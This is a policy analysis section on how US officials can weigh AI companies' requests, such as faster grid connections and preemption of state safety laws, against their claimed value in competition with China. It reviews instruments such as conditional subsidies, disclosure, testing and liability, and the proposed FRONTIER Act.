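Officials can use AI firms' knowledge and take competition with China seriously without accepting the firms' claims on trust or granting everything they ask. They can grant part of a request, grant it with conditions or for a limited time, or refuse it and deal with the underlying problem another way. For example, the government could speed up the permits that OpenAI wanted in March 2025, but lend the company no money and make it pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need.

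### Six instruments and their drawbacks

Conditional support gives a company money or a permit in return for specific duties, and the company loses the benefit if it doesn't perform them. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised chip factories in the United States, worked this way. Recipients agreed not to expand advanced chip making in China for ten years, and those with large grants had to share profits if they far exceeded forecasts. SEMATECH's members had to match the public money they received. The main objection is that governments don't always keep to their own conditions. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10 per cent of Intel in exchange for grants it had not yet paid. Intel said the deal also cancelled the profit-sharing and repayment terms on money it had already received.

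An exemption with an end date lets officials see its effects before deciding whether to renew it. But temporary favours are often extended. In 1957 Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies for ten years, and it has repeatedly extended the limit, most recently until 2065. A short exemption may also do little for a company whose data centre takes four years to build.

Government can require a company to disclose the facts behind its claim. If the company says that a state law delays its work, officials can ask how long the law has delayed every project, not only the worst-affected one. Disclosure can also cover harm to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill that would require annual reports on the environmental effects of every AI data centre above 50 megawatts. A 2024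 Senate bill would have made such reporting voluntary. However, reports take staff time, a government file of company secrets attracts spies, and officials may not understand what they receive.

Government needs its own testers to check such reports. A June 2026 discussion draft in the House would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, or about 0.015 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Hiring testers is harder than funding them, because few people can do this work and the laboratories also want to hire them.

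Testing can also cause delay. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If every review took the full 60 days, the public lead would shrink by one to two months. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release its model. That would keep a queue from building up, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the testers were busy.

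Liability makes a company pay for the harm its models cause, so it has a reason to take precautions that no official thought of. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay claims, and an insurer can charge careless companies more. American nuclear plants must carry $500 million of cover per site, and their operators share further costs up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The main objection is that a disaster could cost more than the company owns. A company worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could lose only a tenth of that amount. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, and some large insurers already exclude AI. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to rare disasters.

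Purchasing standards let government refuse models that fail its tests, while companies remain free to sell those models to everyone else. A company that earns its money from consumers can ignore the standards. Officials can also choose a bad standard, and critics of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic think the Pentagon did so by demanding fewer limits on Claude. A bill by Gottheimer and Nick LaLota would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill would protect against some security risks, but agencies would lose access to some of the cheapest models.

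### How much current arrangements leave to the firms

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves the most discretion to the firms. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. Its advantage is speed, since the companies signed within weeks of asking for rules.

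CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary too, but they give government some evidence of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and agreed to provide access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind also works with CAISI. But a company can stop cooperating, and CAISI cannot block a release.

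Illinois goes further with SB 315, the only state law that requires an outside evaluation of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a similar duty nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026.

| Arrangement | Must firms take part? | Who checks them | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
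| White House accord | No | An external auditor | No legal penalty |
| CAISI agreements | No | Government testers | No legal penalty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Outside evaluators | They break state law |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Yes | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

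- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish and follow a safety framework. An outside auditor would check each year that it did.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed.

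The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the verifier would send its assessment to the company and the department at the same time, every six months. Officials would therefore not depend on the company to pass on bad news.

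King strongly supports the bill and argues that verifiers can keep up with the technology better than standards Congress writes into law. He also thinks they would compete to do good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But each company would choose and pay its own verifier, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. As safeguards, the bill would let Commerce revoke a verifier's licence and require Congress's auditors to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

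King himself points out two gaps. A new laboratory could spend well over $10 billion and still escape the top tier because it had not yet earned anything. And officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

A further objection is that the bill would let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. It treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the developers doing this weighing would have a strong incentive to release. A verifier would check the result for very large developers, but verifiers don't answer to voters either.

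Government would make the decision itself only in an emergency. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. This power would cover models inside a laboratory, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Federal officials could not restrict a model for catastrophic risk in any other way. That might prevent surprises like the June directive on Anthropic's models, unless officials cited a different danger.

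### From a three-year bar to a floor

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June discussion draft, which Obernolte and Trahan called the Great American AI Act. For three years, the draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this would have displaced laws on much more than catastrophic risk, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft's audit duties would have expired at the same time as the exemption, so firms could not have kept the exemption after those duties ended.

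In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the draft and warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the three-year bar in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good.

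The July bill limited preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

The bill also dropped the three-year limit, which made preemption permanent. ARI objected that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives officials 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Illinois could therefore lose its audits long before federal audits began.

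On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that turns the bar into a floor. If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a floor would still let a state require a report within 24 hours, but it would override a state rule that allowed 15 days. A ceiling would override both state rules.

Other cases are harder to judge. One state might allow 15 days but also make companies search their test records every month. Whether its law is more protective than the federal one depends on whether a court compares each duty separately or the two laws as a whole. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide such questions. Trahan's summary did not come with the bill's full text.

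If federal law only set a floor, companies might still have to follow several strict state laws. But Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that California, New York and Illinois already let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard that is roughly equivalent or stricter. A federal law would therefore remove much of the duplication even without preemption, but only if it were strong, so firms that mainly want uniform rules have a reason to support a strong one.

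As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Obernolte said in late November that Congress could pass an AI package by the end of the year. But he has not endorsed Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

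Bills that have not become law expire when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators and about 259 representatives fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In February, Trump's White House opposed similar duties at state level, calling a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". Keith reports that at the panel on 1 December, neither Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, nor EPIC's Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

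### A test for requests

The six premises of the argument from rivalry suggest six questions that officials can ask about any request:

1. Which meaning of winning is at stake? (Premises 1 and 2)
2. How many months of lead would the measure protect? (Premise 3)
3. Who gains, besides the firm? (Premise 4)
4. Who pays, in money, safety or lost rights? (Premise 5)
5. Would a narrower measure do as well? (Premise 5)
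6. What evidence from outside the firm supports the answers? (Premise 6)

If a measure does not protect a lead or otherwise help in the competition with China, officials can leave China out of the discussion. The measure may still be worth adopting for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs for everyone.

When a measure does protect a lead, officials can combine the answers in a rough calculation. Let *m* be the number of months protected, and *C* the measure's net cost to the public, leaving aside any effect on the lead. The measure is worth granting if a month of lead is worth more than *C*/*m*. For example, a measure that protects two months of lead and costs the public $1 billion is worth granting only if a month of lead is worth more than $500 million.

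Officials will often estimate *m* and *C* badly, and people disagree about how to put a price on deaths or illness. But an official who grants a request without estimating them is still relying on an estimate, usually the firm's. The calculation also does not account for whether the people who bear the losses had a say, so officials have to consider that separately.

### Faster power connections for data centres

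Suppose AI firms ask to connect data centres before utilities finish upgrading the grid, and offer to use less power during shortages. More computing power helps laboratories train models and businesses use them, so granting the request would serve both the lead in models and their wide use at home.

Slow grid connections would shrink the American lead, but only to a limited extent. Suppose they left American laboratories with a tenth less computing power for a year. If progress were proportional to computing power, which is a generous estimate of its effect, the laboratories would lose a tenth of a year's progress, or about five weeks. They would lose less if they could train elsewhere, or if electrical transformers took longer to get than grid connections.

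Frontier AI firms would gain, as would builders, electricians and ordinary cloud companies. Households and neighbours could face higher bills, pollution and noise, and customers might have to pay for a power line to a data centre that never opened. These harms have political consequences. In the 2026 elections voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

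Congress is already considering narrower versions. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bill, which would change federal permitting and require the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from data centres' costs. Combining faster permits with that protection would give the firms much of what they need without making other customers pay for it.

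Officials can check most of the important facts without relying on the firms. Grid operators know how long projects wait, manufacturers know when transformers will arrive, and PJM's market monitor estimates the effect of data centres on prices. So there is a good case for connecting data centres faster if they cut their power use at peak times and pay for their grid upgrades. The same evidence doesn't support OpenAI's request for public loans, because a lack of money doesn't delay grid connections.

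### A ceiling on state safety laws

The firms might ask Congress to stop states from setting stricter safety rules than the federal ones. This request mostly concerns the US lead over China in AI models. Blocking stricter state rules would recover the few days by which existing state laws probably shorten that lead. It would save much more time only if a state were about to require a licence for every new model.

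The firms would save on compliance and avoid some legal risk. The public would gain if one good national rule replaced several inconsistent ones. People whom a stricter state rule would have protected would lose that protection, and the loss would be greatest in the first years, before the federal verifiers were ready.

Preempting less state law would still address much of the firms' concern. Congress could set minimum standards that states may exceed, override only state rules that make it impossible to obey federal law, or leave state audits in place until federal ones begin. It could also preempt only state licensing of models, the rule most likely to cause months of delay.

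Outside evidence suggests only small delays, and neither OpenAI's submission nor CCIA's estimate measures the US lead. On this evidence, competition with China doesn't justify a federal ceiling on state rules. Someone could still support a ceiling because uniform rules are simpler, but they would have to show that the federal rules are good enough to replace the state ones.

### Where supporters and opponents would disagree

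The table gives invented but plausible values for both requests. For the ceiling, both sides assume an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. The supporter thinks losing the stricter state laws would raise the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the opponent thinks it would raise it by 1 percentage point.

| | Months of lead protected | Net public cost | A month of lead must be worth at least |
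|---|---|---|---|
| Power connections, supporter | 2 | $500 million | $250 million |
| Power connections, opponent | 0.25 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Ceiling, supporter | 2 | $100 million | $50 million |
| Ceiling, opponent | 0.1 | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Supporters and opponents could agree completely about the danger from China and still disagree about both requests. Even if they all valued a month of lead at $1 billion, the supporters would grant both requests and the opponents would refuse them.

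A condition can lead them to agree on the power request. If data centres paid for their own grid upgrades and the opponent's estimate of the public cost fell to $200 million, a month of lead would need to be worth only $800 million to justify the request, and the opponent would also approve it.

The dispute over the ceiling is harder to settle because it depends on predictions about future state laws. The supporter's estimate of two months is based on his assumption that a state will soon pass a law much stricter than SB 53. If he counted only the laws now in force and accepted the opponent's figure of 0.1 months, a month of lead would have to be worth $1 billion, 20 times as much as before, even with his own low estimate of the risk.
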